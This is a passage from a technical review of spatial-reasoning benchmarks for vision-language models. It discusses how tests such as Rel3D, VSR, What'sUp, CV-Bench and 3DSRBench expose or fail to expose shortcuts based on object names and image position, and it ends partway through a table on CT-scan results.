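The names helped more with vertical relations than with horizontal ones. The names-only network scored 70.3% on "under" and 60.4% on "above", but 51.7% on "to the left of" and 54.1% on "to the right of", where guessing gives 50%. This difference fits the effect of gravity described earlier, and it persisted even though the annotators had been trying to defeat this kind of guess. The boxes-only network scored 66.9% on "behind", although a box contains no depth information. The height-distance correlation and the smaller size of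 distant objects could each explain some of that.

Unlike object names, the coordinates of the two bounding boxes are the evidence a model ought to use to judge whether one object is "to the left of" another from the viewer's side. A high score from boxes alone shows that a test seldom requires depth, orientation or object shape, but not that a model could pass it without the layout.

The names-only score, like that of the category-only baseline, shows what a model could have used but not whether it did. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point more generally about tests that withhold part of the input. Researchers in language processing had the same problem with tests of whether one sentence follows from another. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that classifiers given only the second sentence beat chance, which left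 open whether models given both were ignoring the first.

Yang's group also recorded which test items each model got wrong and computed how strongly these errors correlated between each pair of models. The errors of all five full models correlated with those of the boxes-only network, at 0.31 to 0.60. Correlations with the names-only network were 0.22 and 0.33 for two models and below 0.1 for the other three. The data contained the same correlation between object names and answers for all five models, but three showed hardly any sign of following it.

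Models can also make the same errors because some items are hard for any model. That probably explains little here, because the errors of the two blind networks were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Still, correlated errors are indirect evidence. A more direct test would be to change the relation in a picture, keep the objects the same and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Scenes that differ by one movement

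Photographs are difficult to edit in this way, so *Rel3D*, by Ankit Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020), used computer-generated scenes. (Yash Goyal, who led the work on VQA v2, is a different researcher.) Crowd workers received a relation such as "painting over bed" and arranged two three-dimensional objects in an empty room to make the relation true. In another task, workers had to make it false with the smallest possible change. They could move or turn only one of the objects, along or around an axis that the software picked at random.

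The researchers rendered both scenes from the same set of camera positions, and three people checked each image. The final dataset has 9,990 scenes in 4,995 minimal pairs, with 67 kinds of object and 30 relations. About 20% of the false scenes look unnatural, such as those where a chair hangs in the air, but they are still valid counterexamples to the relation.

Pairing lowers the score of a model that answers from the object names, because the model gives the same answer to both scenes and gets exactly one right. If it did this on half the pairs and used the scene correctly on the rest, it would score 75% overall. A model with the same habit would score 97% on the invented test of skies, lamps, footwear and rugs.

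| What the model receives | SpatialSense | Rel3D |
|---|---|---|
| Object names | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| Boxes | 68.8% | 74.1% |
| Image, boxes and, for some models, names | 66.3–71.3% | 72.3–73.3% |
| People | 94.6% | 94.3% |

The two datasets use different relations and average their scores differently, so the useful comparison is within each column. Rel3D is designed so that object names don't help predict the relation. The boxes still help a great deal, because moving an object usually moves its box. All four full models scored slightly below the boxes-only network, so access to the pixels gave no improvement over the coordinates alone.

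The scenes contained more information than the boxes. A small network that received the objects' true 3D positions, sizes and orientations scored 85.0%. Goyal and colleagues also found that models trained on complete pairs outperformed models trained on unpaired scenes while using about a quarter as many examples.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model given only the object names scores 50%. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some trivial patterns in language datasets are visible only to a model with the full input. For example, if "cup on table" were true in every photograph of a kitchen and false in every photograph of a garden, a model would score 50% from the names alone but could score 100% from the names and the background. Rel3D avoids this shortcut because the two scenes in each pair share their background, lighting and camera positions. However,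 its rooms are empty and its objects are synthetic, so the results may not carry over to cluttered photographs.

### Visual Spatial Reasoning

*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) returned to real photographs and a much wider vocabulary. Its dataset, VSR, has 10,972 items, each pairing a COCO image with a caption such as "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench". The model has to decide whether the caption is true. The captions use 66 relations, including "facing", "touching" and "far from" as well as the usual directions.

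An annotator wrote each caption by looking at two photographs of the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and choosing a listed relation that was true of one photograph and false of the other. Each caption therefore began with one true and one false image, which makes it harder to guess the label from the object names. At least three other people then judged each caption-image pair, and Liu and colleagues dropped the pairs on which too few of these judges agreed with the original label. The control is looser than in Rel3D, because two photographs of a cat and a laptop differ in many other ways, and because dropping a single caption-image pair can leave a caption with only one of its images.

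People scored 95.4% on a sample of 500 items. The scores for models belong to the systems of that time, three of which the researchers trained on VSR itself:

| Model | Random split | Unseen-concept split |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| ViLT | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| CLIP, without training on VSR | 56.0% | 54.5% |

These figures are now out of date. *SpatialChain* reports 79.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% for a fine-tuned open model with 8 billion parameters on the test of the same name. That test's questions differ from VSR's, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress on VSR.

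Unlike VisualBERT, LXMERT and ViLT received explicit information about position in the image. All three received the captions and could have learned from the object names, yet VisualBERT scored only 5 points above chance. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that object names helped little in VSR and that much of the better models' advantage came from the position information.

The unseen-concept split tests for memorised combinations. Liu and colleagues used different kinds of object for training and testing, so a model tested on dogs had seen no captions about dogs during its training on VSR. LXMERT lost 9 points and ViLT 6, a large part of their margin over chance. The split also has fewer training examples, but scores on it had levelled off at about three quarters of them, so the smaller training set is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

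That loss could mean that the models had learned which relation goes with which objects, or that they didn't know enough about the unseen objects. The drop was largest for relations of proximity, from nearly 75% to chance. What counts as "near" is different for a person and an oven than for a person and a train, so a model needs some knowledge of the objects to apply the word correctly. Without that knowledge, a model could still fail even if it used the image well. The split can also miss a shortcut. A model may have learned from earlier training on other data where dogs and shoes usually appear, and keeping them out of the VSR training set doesn't remove that knowledge.

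Later work on VSR distinguished between some of these possibilities. *Towards Grounded Visual Spatial Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models* (2023) found that LXMERT could judge a caption correctly without having located the objects it named. Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre (2024), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models*, replaced each photograph with a list of object names and box coordinates. After extra training on automatically generated examples, a text-only language model outperformed the vision-language baselines. The extra training helped when the list included the coordinates, so this model used positions as well as names.

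Object names were still slightly useful to a model without a picture. *VoCoT* (2024) tested two models on the VSR captions with every image replaced by a black one. The first, trained to tie its reasoning to image regions, answered "no" 99% of the time. The second, which reasoned in text alone, answered "yes" to 26% of the captions and was right in 54.1% of those cases, slightly better than chance. With the real images, reasoning in text alone had given the best VSR score in that study. *VoCoT* attributes that score partly to guesses based on language, for example that a television is more likely to be on a table than under it.

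## 2023 and 2024: tests built to break the correlation

Ordinary photo collections contain few photos of objects in unusual positions. When Kamath and colleagues searched Google Images in 2023 for a mug under a table, they found no accurate picture, so they arranged the objects and took the photographs themselves. They also had reason to doubt scores on existing tests. In some items of VALSE, a 2022 test, a model must choose between two captions that differ only in a spatial preposition. GPT-1, a 2018 language model that cannot take images, scored 27 percentage points above chance on these items.

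### Four arrangements of the same objects

Their test, What'sUp, has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. Each set shows the same two objects, and only their arrangement changes. In Subset A, an object such as a mug is on, under, or to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. For one set, the researchers used treats to coax a dog onto a table, because photographs usually show dogs under tables. In Subset B, one object is in front of, behind, or to the left or right of another on a black tabletop. The camera stood on a tripod, and the lighting and background hardly changed.

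What'sUp gives a model one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition, and the model has to pick the right caption. Each pair of objects is photographed once in each of four relations, so a model that always picks "on" because mugs are usually on tables gets one of the four photographs right. No other guess based only on the object names does better, so a category-only baseline scores 25%, the same as random guessing. The minimal pairs that Goyal and colleagues rendered for Rel3D also guard against this shortcut, but What'sUp uses real photographs.

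Kamath and colleagues scored models on single photographs, on pairs showing opposite relations (such as "on" and "under"), and on whole sets. A model gets credit for a pair or a set only if it is right about every photograph in it.

| | Single photographs | Opposite pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Always the usual relation | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Subset A | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
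| BLIP-VQA, Subset A | 57.8% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| BLIP-VQA, Subset B | 37.7% | 21.1% | 0% |

CLIP, which rates how well a caption fits an image, beat chance on single photographs but got far fewer pairs right than random guessing would. It seems to have given its highest scores to much the same captions however the objects were arranged. Either guessing from the object names or defaulting to a particular answer would produce this result, so the pair score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

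BLIP-VQA is the model BLIP further trained on VQA v2, where it came close to human accuracy. Its scores on Subset A imply that it got exactly one of the two opposite pairs right in about 85% of the sets and almost never got both right.

### Two companion sets of ordinary photographs

Kamath and colleagues built two more tests from existing collections. COCO-spatial has 2,687 images, and GQA-spatial has 1,451 images from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs. Some captions describe where one object is in the picture, and others describe where one object is relative to another. Each image comes with two captions that use opposites, such as "above" and "below", because in a natural photograph one object can be both above another and to its left. Each object must cover at least 3% of the image.

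| Part | Relations | Is each relation equally common for the same objects? |
|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, Subset A | On, under, left, right | Yes, by design |
| What'sUp, Subset B | In front, behind, left, right | Yes, by design |
| COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, one object | Top or bottom, left or right | Not controlled |
| COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, two objects | Above or below, left or right | Not controlled |

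The filters on the companion sets make the questions clearer but don't remove the correlation between category and position. If kites are at the top of most COCO photographs, they are probably at the top of most COCO-spatial items too. Kamath and colleagues list 50% as the score of both random guessing and a text-only model on these sets. The corresponding 25% for What'sUp follows from its design, but nothing guarantees that a text-only model would score 50% on the companion sets, and the paper describes no text-only run that measured it.

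There is some evidence that models can guess answers on GQA without seeing the image. *Cambrian-1* (2024), a study of how to build VLMs, compared models with and without visual input. Without it, they still scored nearly 40 points above random guessing on GQA as a whole. GQA covers much more than position, so this result doesn't give a figure for GQA-spatial.

Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models. The 56% they report for BLIP-VQA is the average of its scores on three tests, 47.8% on What'sUp, 62.0% on COCO-spatial and 58.4% on GQA-spatial. Random guessing averages 41.7%, and people averaged 98.8% on samples of 100 items from each test. The best model, a version of XVLM with further training on COCO, averaged 60.4%. XVLM's earlier training had included boxes around objects. This version averaged more than 9 points higher than BLIP-VQA on COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, which use natural photographs,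 but scored nearly 6 points lower on What'sUp. A model that had learned where things usually are would show this pattern, though greater familiarity with COCO's pictures could also explain it.

### Rare prepositions and failed fixes

To find out why the models did so badly, Kamath and colleagues counted prepositions in the captions of LAION-2B. After they removed non-spatial uses such as "under $25", spatial prepositions appeared in about 0.2% of captions. "To the left of" appeared in roughly one caption in 200,000. Some of the remaining uses were ambiguous, since "left" can mean the viewer's left or that of a person in the picture.

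The training method may also do little to teach models prepositions. CLIP learns to match each image to its own caption among thousands of others. Those captions rarely differ only in a preposition, so recognising the dog and the table is usually enough to find the right one. Kamath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and a test of CLIP's internal representations fits it. They took the representation of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under a table, and added that of a bowl under a table. The result should have been closest to the representation of a bowl on a table, but the arithmetic worked in only 9% of such cases, compared with 61% when it used colours instead of prepositions.

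They then tried several remedies. In one, they used images from another collection to estimate how much CLIP favoured each caption in general, then subtracted that preference. This should have raised accuracy if a strong preference for the usual relation had been hiding spatial knowledge. On Subset A, CLIP's score on opposite pairs rose from 0.5% to 8.7%, little better than the 6.3% expected from random guessing, and its score on single photographs fell slightly.

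Changing the wording worked better in one case. On the photographs of one object behind another, two CLIP models averaged 52% with captions that used "behind" and 67% with "in the background" (chance is 50%). "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION captions, about four times as often as all the spatial prepositions together. Kamath and colleagues found no other word that was both common and spatially informative.

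Further training on spatial captions had an uneven effect, which is the most relevant here:

| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Before | After training on COCO and GQA relations |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-spatial, one object | 43.7% | 67.2% |
| COCO-spatial, two objects | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| GQA-spatial, one object | 46.5% | 64.4% |
| GQA-spatial, two objects | 47.4% | 54.6% |
| What'sUp | 31.0% | 26.7% |

The model improved on natural photographs and got worse on the staged ones. Kamath and colleagues suggest two explanations, that the staged images were of a different kind from the training images and that the placements in What'sUp were unusual. The second explanation amounts to the category shortcut. The 300,000 training examples came from natural photographs, where a model can lower its errors by learning that some objects are usually at the top. The gains were largest for questions about a single object,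 which also suggests that the model learned this shortcut. But the experiment had no condition without images, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from guessing an object's usual position.

Training on 4 million LAION captions that contained prepositions hardly changed the average. Adding false captions with the preposition reversed made CLIP's training fail altogether. The model could narrow the choice to the true caption and its reversed copy, but did not learn which of the two was right.

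### What a high score on What'sUp means now

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, describe What'sUp and VSR as largely saturated, meaning current models have little room left to improve on them. Results for small open models are more mixed. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports What'sUp scores of 88% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 73% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 62% for Gemma-3-4b and 44% for Pixtral-12B. Both Qwen models scored 100% on the same paper's synthetic pictures of squares and other shapes. Differences in question wording could make these scores hard to compare with those from 2023.

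A model could score about 88% overall and still use the shortcut. If it read every relation correctly except "on" and "under", and always gave the more usual of those two, it would miss one photograph in each set of Subset A, or about 100 of the 820 photographs. Its score on the sets of Subset A would be zero. This is plausible, since Liao and colleagues found on a different test that answers about above and below barely depended on the picture. Ruling out the category shortcut therefore requires scores for whole sets, or separate scores for "on" and "under".

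A high score on the sets of Subset A would show that a model can follow a picture that contradicts the usual relation, but only for two large objects against a plain background. The same model might still rely on the objects' names when the objects are small or the scene is cluttered. The photographs have also been public since 2023, so later models may have seen them in training.

Subset B is a weak test of whether models rely on the correlation between an object's height in the image and its distance from the camera. If the camera was above the level of the tabletop, the object behind also appeared higher in the image, so a model could choose between "in front of" and "behind" by height alone. Keeping the objects the same prevents a model from guessing by category, but it can still guess by height.

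### Three larger tests

What'sUp is small because someone had to arrange every scene. Three tests from 2024 drew on existing images and scenes instead. *Cambrian-1* introduced CV-Bench, whose 2,638 questions include 650 about spatial relations and 600 about which of two objects is closer to the camera. *EmbSpatial-Bench* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,640 generated questions for testing models that might one day guide robots indoors. For *3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), ten annotators wrote 2,772 questions about how objects are arranged in three dimensions.

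| | CV-Bench | EmbSpatial-Bench | 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO and ADE20K photographs for relations, Omni3D for depth | Indoor scenes, some scanned and some simulated | COCO photographs and rendered indoor scenes |
| Answer options | Two objects for depth; number not stated for relations | Four | Two or four, asked in several orders |
| Random guessing | 50% for depth | 25% | 20.9%, or 45.8% if the guesses are consistent |
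| Balanced | No balancing described | The six relations overall | Yes and no answers, and images paired by opposite answers |

For CV-Bench, the researchers generated questions from existing annotations and marked the objects with boxes. People then checked every question and corrected or removed any that were wrong or unclear. This makes the answer key more accurate but does not remove the shortcut, because a question about whether the sky is above the road would pass the check.

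The depth questions include only clear cases, in which the farthest corner of one object is nearer the camera than the closest corner of the other by a set margin. This rule may make the height cue more dependable, because for objects on the same floor, a larger gap in distance usually means a larger gap in height in the image. Min and colleagues found far more items consistent with that cue than counter to it in two tests, CV-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench.

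Du and colleagues took their relations from three-dimensional scenes. One object counts as above another only if its whole box is higher in the image. For questions about above, below, left and right, the options are statements such as "The curtain is left of the shelves", and *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) confirms that there are always four. For depth, the model picks the nearest or farthest of four objects. The six relations (above, below, left, right, close and far) are about equally common overall, but may not be for a particular pair of objects.

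They also tested MiniGPT-v2, an open model from 2023, on images from Matterport3D, a collection of scanned buildings, counting the option with the highest probability as its answer. It scored 91% on "above" and 77% on "below", but only 31% on "left" and 30% on "right". This looks like an effect of the category shortcut, since guessing from object names would produce such a gap.

A preference for vertical words would also help when the options did not include both "above" and "below". Repeating the test without images could have shown whether the model was using the picture, but Du and colleagues did not do this. The gap also depended on the scoring method. When the model had to write out its choice, all four scores were between 20% and 31%.

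After further training on 25,000 similar questions, MiniGPT-v2 scored 84% on "left" and 82% on "right" under the probability method. Object names give little clue to left or right, so most of that gain probably came from the image. Scores on "above" and "below" rose to about 92%, but object names help more with those relations, so that gain may not have come mostly from the image.

### Paired images with opposite answers

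Ma and colleagues addressed the vertical correlation directly, giving the example that pedestrians are often lower than street lights. They looked for complementary images in which the same question has the opposite answer, applying the method of VQA v2 to spatial questions.

To separate height in the room from height in the picture, they also asked which object is higher in the real world, choosing photographs where the camera's tilt makes the image misleading. In one, the camera looks down on a laptop and a statue. The laptop is higher in the room, but comparing the objects' positions in the frame gives the wrong answer.

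For 3DSRBench, Ma and colleagues asked each question once per answer option, with the options in a different order each time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. With two options, independent random guesses succeed a quarter of the time ($\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$). A model that guesses from the object names picks the same answer in both orders, so it succeeds half the time if the images are evenly paired. The appropriate chance level for such a model is therefore the 45.8% for consistent guessing, rather than the 20.9% for random guessing.

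The models they tested, which are now old, did poorly by that standard. On height questions, GPT-4o scored 53.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 49.7% and Qwen-VL-Max 45.1%. Consistent guessing gives 50%, and people scored 92.9%. Scores so close to 50% could come from guessing by name, a mixture of cues or inability to do the task. Ma and colleagues report no test without images, which would help distinguish these explanations.

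The rendered part of 3DSRBench shows the same room from two viewpoints, one at a person's height with the camera nearly level and one at an unusual height or angle. GPT-4o's score fell from 51.2% to 44.3% at the unusual viewpoints, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 59.9% to 49.5%. Such viewpoints weaken the category-position correlation, so a model that relied on it should do worse. Ma and colleagues instead point to the scarcity of such views in training data and to the models' lack of an explicit three-dimensional representation. Their comparison does not separate the three explanations.

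### Why a mirror helps only with left and right

Ma and colleagues added mirrored copies of their images to the test, a method they call FlipEval. Mirroring a photograph moves a logo from the left side of a truck to the right, so the correct answer changes. This counters biases toward answers that put a driver on the left side of a car or a tool in someone's right hand.

Let $\ell_c$ be the share of questions about category $c$ whose answer is "left", and $u_c$ the share whose answer is "upper". A mirror turns every "left" into "right" and leaves every "upper" as it was. With the original and mirrored images together, the shares become

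$$\frac{\ell_c + (1-\ell_c)}{2} = \frac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{u_c + u_c}{2} = u_c$$

Adding a mirrored copy of each photograph puts every category on the left exactly half the time, however lopsided the originals were, but it doesn't change how often a category appears higher or lower in the frame. Mirroring the 1,000 pictures in the invented test of skies, lamps, footwear and rugs would produce 2,000 questions, and the category-only baseline would still get 94% of them right. The correlation between height and distance also remains, because mirroring doesn't change an object's height in the frame or its distance from the camera.

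A vertical test needs a new arrangement of the objects, or a second photograph in which their positions really are reversed. Turning the pictures upside down would balance "upper" and "lower" for each category, but a model could fail on an upside-down kitchen simply because it looks unlike ordinary photographs. The question can also become ambiguous. When a picture of a lamp above a table is upside down, the lamp is below the table in the frame but still above it in the room.

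### Balancing answers and balancing within categories

Test designers usually balance something, and the choice determines which habits the test can expose. Shuffling the options stops a model from profiting by always choosing "A". It does not trouble a model that answers "lower" for shoes, because the model finds "lower" wherever it is in the list. Nor is it enough to make "upper" and "lower" equally common, as the invented test showed. That condition is only $P(a) = \tfrac12$ for each answer $a$. Removing the category shortcut takes a stronger one:

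$$P(a \mid c) = \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every category } c$$

When each category appears equally often with each of the two answers, the category-only baseline falls to 50% and the mutual information between category and answer is zero. The answers are then also balanced overall, but overall balance does not guarantee balance within each category.

The stronger condition is expensive to meet with natural photographs. The invented test has 60 counter items, so keeping one consistent item from the same category for each of them leaves only 120 of the 1,000 questions:

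| Category | Upper half | Lower half | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ceiling lamps | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Footwear | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Rugs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With 120 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Kamath and colleagues staged their photographs, which avoids discarding most of a collection but limits the test to scenes that someone can arrange.

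Relation questions pose a further problem, because their answers can be balanced without removing the shortcut. If a test asks whether the lamp in a photograph is above or below the table, and then whether the table is above or below the lamp, "above" and "below" are each correct once, yet a model that guesses from the object names gets both questions right. The answers have to be balanced for the names in a fixed order, which requires different pictures. Ma and colleagues' extra questions, which ask which object is lower where the original asked which is higher, have the same limitation. Of their controls, only the paired images act on the vertical correlation.

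Scores on CV-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench are hard to interpret because neither test balances answers within categories, so a model could earn part of its score from object names. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) reports that InternVL3-8B scores 83.2% on CV-Bench, which includes counting questions, and 75.4% on EmbSpatial-Bench. A newer depth test, 3DCueBench, from *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* (2026), does balance cues by design. It has 400 questions about distance from the camera and 400 about distance from another object, with each group balanced and audited separately.

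## 2025: scores that survive without layout or image

Researchers can also check an existing test by withholding something a model should need and measuring how far the score falls. In 2025, one group scrambled the layout of the picture before it reached the language model, and another removed the picture.

### Shuffling the visual tokens

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM that turns each image into 576 visual tokens. They shuffled these tokens just before the language model received them. If the model relied on token order to locate objects, its answers about position should have become much worse.

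| Test | Usual order | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 78.20% | 77.35% | −0.85 |
| POPE | 87.30% | 87.10% | −0.20 |
| GQA | 61.36% | 58.62% | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench, 2D questions | 56.59% | 56.26% | −0.33 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that VLMs tend to treat a picture as a "bag of tokens", an unordered collection of contents. But these tests are weak evidence for a claim about position, because a model can answer many of the questions without the layout, even if it would use the layout when a question required it. POPE questions are about whether an object is present, VQA v2 has questions of every sort, and the 2D part of CV-Bench mixes counting with spatial relations.

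They also removed spatial detail by averaging neighbouring tokens, reducing their number from 576 to 256, 64, 16 and then one. Scores on GQA, POPE and the 2D part of CV-Bench fell by 8.5% at worst. Averaging all the tokens into one can lose the layout entirely. If each token were the sum of a code for its content and a code for its place, a picture with a cup on the left and a plate on the right would have the same average as one with the two swapped. The average can distinguish the two pictures only if the encoder has already combined content and place in some other way.

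Qi's group retrained the model for each number of tokens, so the result shows how well a model can learn to perform with so few tokens, not what the original model used. They acknowledge that the small drops in score could be due to the tests as much as to the model.

To remove the help that object names provide, they built a synthetic test with 500 images, each showing two to six coloured shapes in random positions, and 3,000 questions, such as which colour is at the bottom of the image. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.6% on questions about colour and absolute position. If those questions all ask for the colour at a given place, choosing at random among the colours present would score about 29%. Colours have no usual place in these images, so the model must have had access to some of the layout. It scored much lower on questions about relations between objects, between 34% and 39%.

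Qi and colleagues blame the size of the visual tokens. As lists of numbers, these had lengths between about 10 and 1,000, compared with about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. They argue that the language model learns to compensate by giving visual tokens little attention, which also weakens the position code. If $\alpha$ is the attention given to a visual token, $\ell$ the raw score behind it and $\phi$ the angle contributed by the rotary code, then

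$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial \phi} = \alpha\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi} - \sum_k \alpha_k \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \phi}\right)$$

The effect of the angle is multiplied by $\alpha$, so it is small when attention is small. The derivation assumes that the vectors used to compute attention grow in proportion to the tokens. When the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens rescaled to the length of text tokens, its score rose from 56.6% to 59.3% on the synthetic test and from 56.6% to 59.9% on the CV-Bench questions. Adding features from earlier layers of the vision encoder raised the synthetic score further, to 64.8%, which suggests that the encoder contained useful position information.

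### Position inside the tokens

The shuffle happens after the vision encoder has used each patch's position. If patch $i$ is in row $r_i$ and column $c_i$, its token is

$$x_i = f(\text{image}, r_i, c_i)$$

The language model normally receives $x_i$ in slot $i$ of its input. After the shuffle, it receives $x_{\pi(i)}$ in that slot instead. The slot no longer matches the patch's place in the picture, but the token's values already depend on the patch's row and column. A model could therefore still infer from those values roughly where everything was.

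*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* provides evidence for this in newer models. Its main experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B and pictures of three coloured squares in a line. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the squares' tokens to predict whether each square was first, second or third. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures. They also gave consistent answers for empty background patches within strips lined up with each square, so the background tokens also carried information about the layout.

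A probe only shows that information is present, so the researchers also changed that information. They swapped the left and right strips of one picture for the opposite strips of another, choosing pictures in which the colours would stay the same. This changed only the position information inside the tokens and left the slots as they were. The model's answer switched to the square on the other side. Swapping the squares' tokens without the background around them did not reliably change the answer.

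Shuffling changes the slots and leaves the contents alone. This test did the reverse, and the answer followed the contents. The slots are still of some use, however. When the researchers removed the encoder's position information, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one-in-three chance level, because the language model partly rebuilt the order of the squares in its middle layers.

The same signal mattered in ordinary photographs. On COCO-spatial, the researchers strengthened it by adding the probes' directions to every visual token, which raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60% to 82%. With random directions, accuracy was 65%. They chose the strength separately for each question, which biases both figures upward, but the gap suggests that some of the model's errors came from a position signal that was too weak.

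None of these models was LLaVA-1.5, so the experiments do not establish why its scores held up after shuffling. They do show that a model can be unaffected by token order and still have access to the layout. Cui and colleagues later tested this more directly by editing the encoder's position code. Token order matters more in some systems than in others. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025), which studies language models for three-dimensional scenes, found that keeping visual tokens in their usual order gave better results than putting them in a new random order at every pass.

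### Training a text-only model on the test

Running a model without the picture, as in the blank-image test, shows only what it can already guess. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model could learn to guess from patterns in a particular test. They divided the test's questions into five parts, trained Qwen2-7B, a language model, on the wording and correct answers of four parts, and scored it on the fifth without images. They repeated this until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. This avoids the flaw of a category-only baseline fitted and scored on the same questions.

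For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the answer is to the correct value.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
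| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench contains questions about the sizes, distances and directions of objects in videos of indoor scenes. Many of its questions, like those in CV-Bench, are generated from templates. MMStar and MMMU are general tests, included for comparison. Before training, the model scored about the same without images on MMStar as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so those scores alone would have made the two look equally resistant to shortcuts. The gain on CV-Bench is less stable than the others, ranging from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training.

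In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that mention one. A model can therefore guess which object is closer from the names, without comparing heights in the image. A text-only audit can't detect the correlation between height and distance, which is visible only in the picture. The 13.1-point gain combines counting, spatial relations and distance, so it doesn't show how much of the score on "above" and "below" comes from object names.

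Models can learn such patterns without access to the test. Brown's group trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video VLM, on 10,000 questions made with the same templates as VSI-Bench but from other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with video and almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, without it. The model may also have learned something about space, but it could have made most of that improvement from the text alone.

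Brown and colleagues also describe a procedure that uses the per-question scores to repair a test. It removes the most guessable questions in batches and rescores the rest after each batch, since removing some questions changes how predictable the others are. For the cleaned test they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, they instead wrote filters by hand for each type of question and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

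| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Trained model's advantage from video |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 12.4 points |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 points |
| Automated removal within each question type | 54% | 14.1–14.7 points |
| Filters written by hand | 54% | 16.7 points |

With the hand-written filters, the trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. Comparison with random removal shows that the wider gap between the two scores came from which questions were removed, not how many. The filters also changed what the test measures, removing 86% of the direction questions of medium difficulty but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the audit on the cleaned test, so pruning could have created new patterns in it. They did not prune CV-Bench.

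### Screening questions by hand

In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?*, Jingping Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced SpatialMQA, a set of 5,392 multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs. They tried to avoid questions that could be guessed, such as those based on the statement "the book is above the bus", which common sense is enough to reject.

Three students wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid any that were answerable from prior knowledge. Another student checked each question for this problem and sent back those that failed to be corrected, until 90% of a batch passed. One of the paper's main authors then inspected a fifth of each batch. The writers also removed options that made no sense for the objects. For example, a question about where a motorcycle is relative to a car offers left, right, in front and behind, but not above or below.

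Removing those options made a measurable difference. On 500 questions, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Options offered | Random choice | GPT-4o without image | GPT-4o with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six relations | 17.2% | 26.4% | 33.8% |
| Only sensible relations | 27.2% | 27.8% | 40.2% |

Without the images, GPT-4o beat random choice by 9 points when given all six options, but had almost no advantage when given only the sensible ones. People without the images did no better, scoring 24.4%, and 25% on questions whose answer was "above" or "below". With the images, people scored 98.4%.

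A low score without images means that guessing does little to raise a model's score on the test. The models may still guess, but the screening removes the questions on which a strong expectation would show. For example, a model might use the picture to answer a question about a motorcycle and a car, yet answer "lower" for any pair of shoes. Object names alone can't explain the low scores with images either. About 60% of the questions require taking the viewpoint of someone or something in the picture, and failure to do so was the most common error Liu and colleagues found in GPT-4o and one open model.

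### Organs with fixed places

In medical scans, by contrast, expectations about position are very strong. The liver is on the right side of nearly everyone's body, and the stomach is to its left. Because internal organs are not arranged symmetrically, category predicts left and right better in scans than in most ordinary photographs. The exceptions matter, because some people have mirrored organs, and tumours or surgery can displace organs.

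In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped and rotated 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans, then asked four models yes-or-no questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" They instructed the models to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. All four scored about 50%, which is chance.

Chance performance alone could mean that the models cannot read CT scans. Wolf and colleagues therefore scored the left-right answers again, using the organs' normal positions in the body as the correct answers.

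| Model | Correct by the image | Correct by standard anatomy |
|---|---|---|
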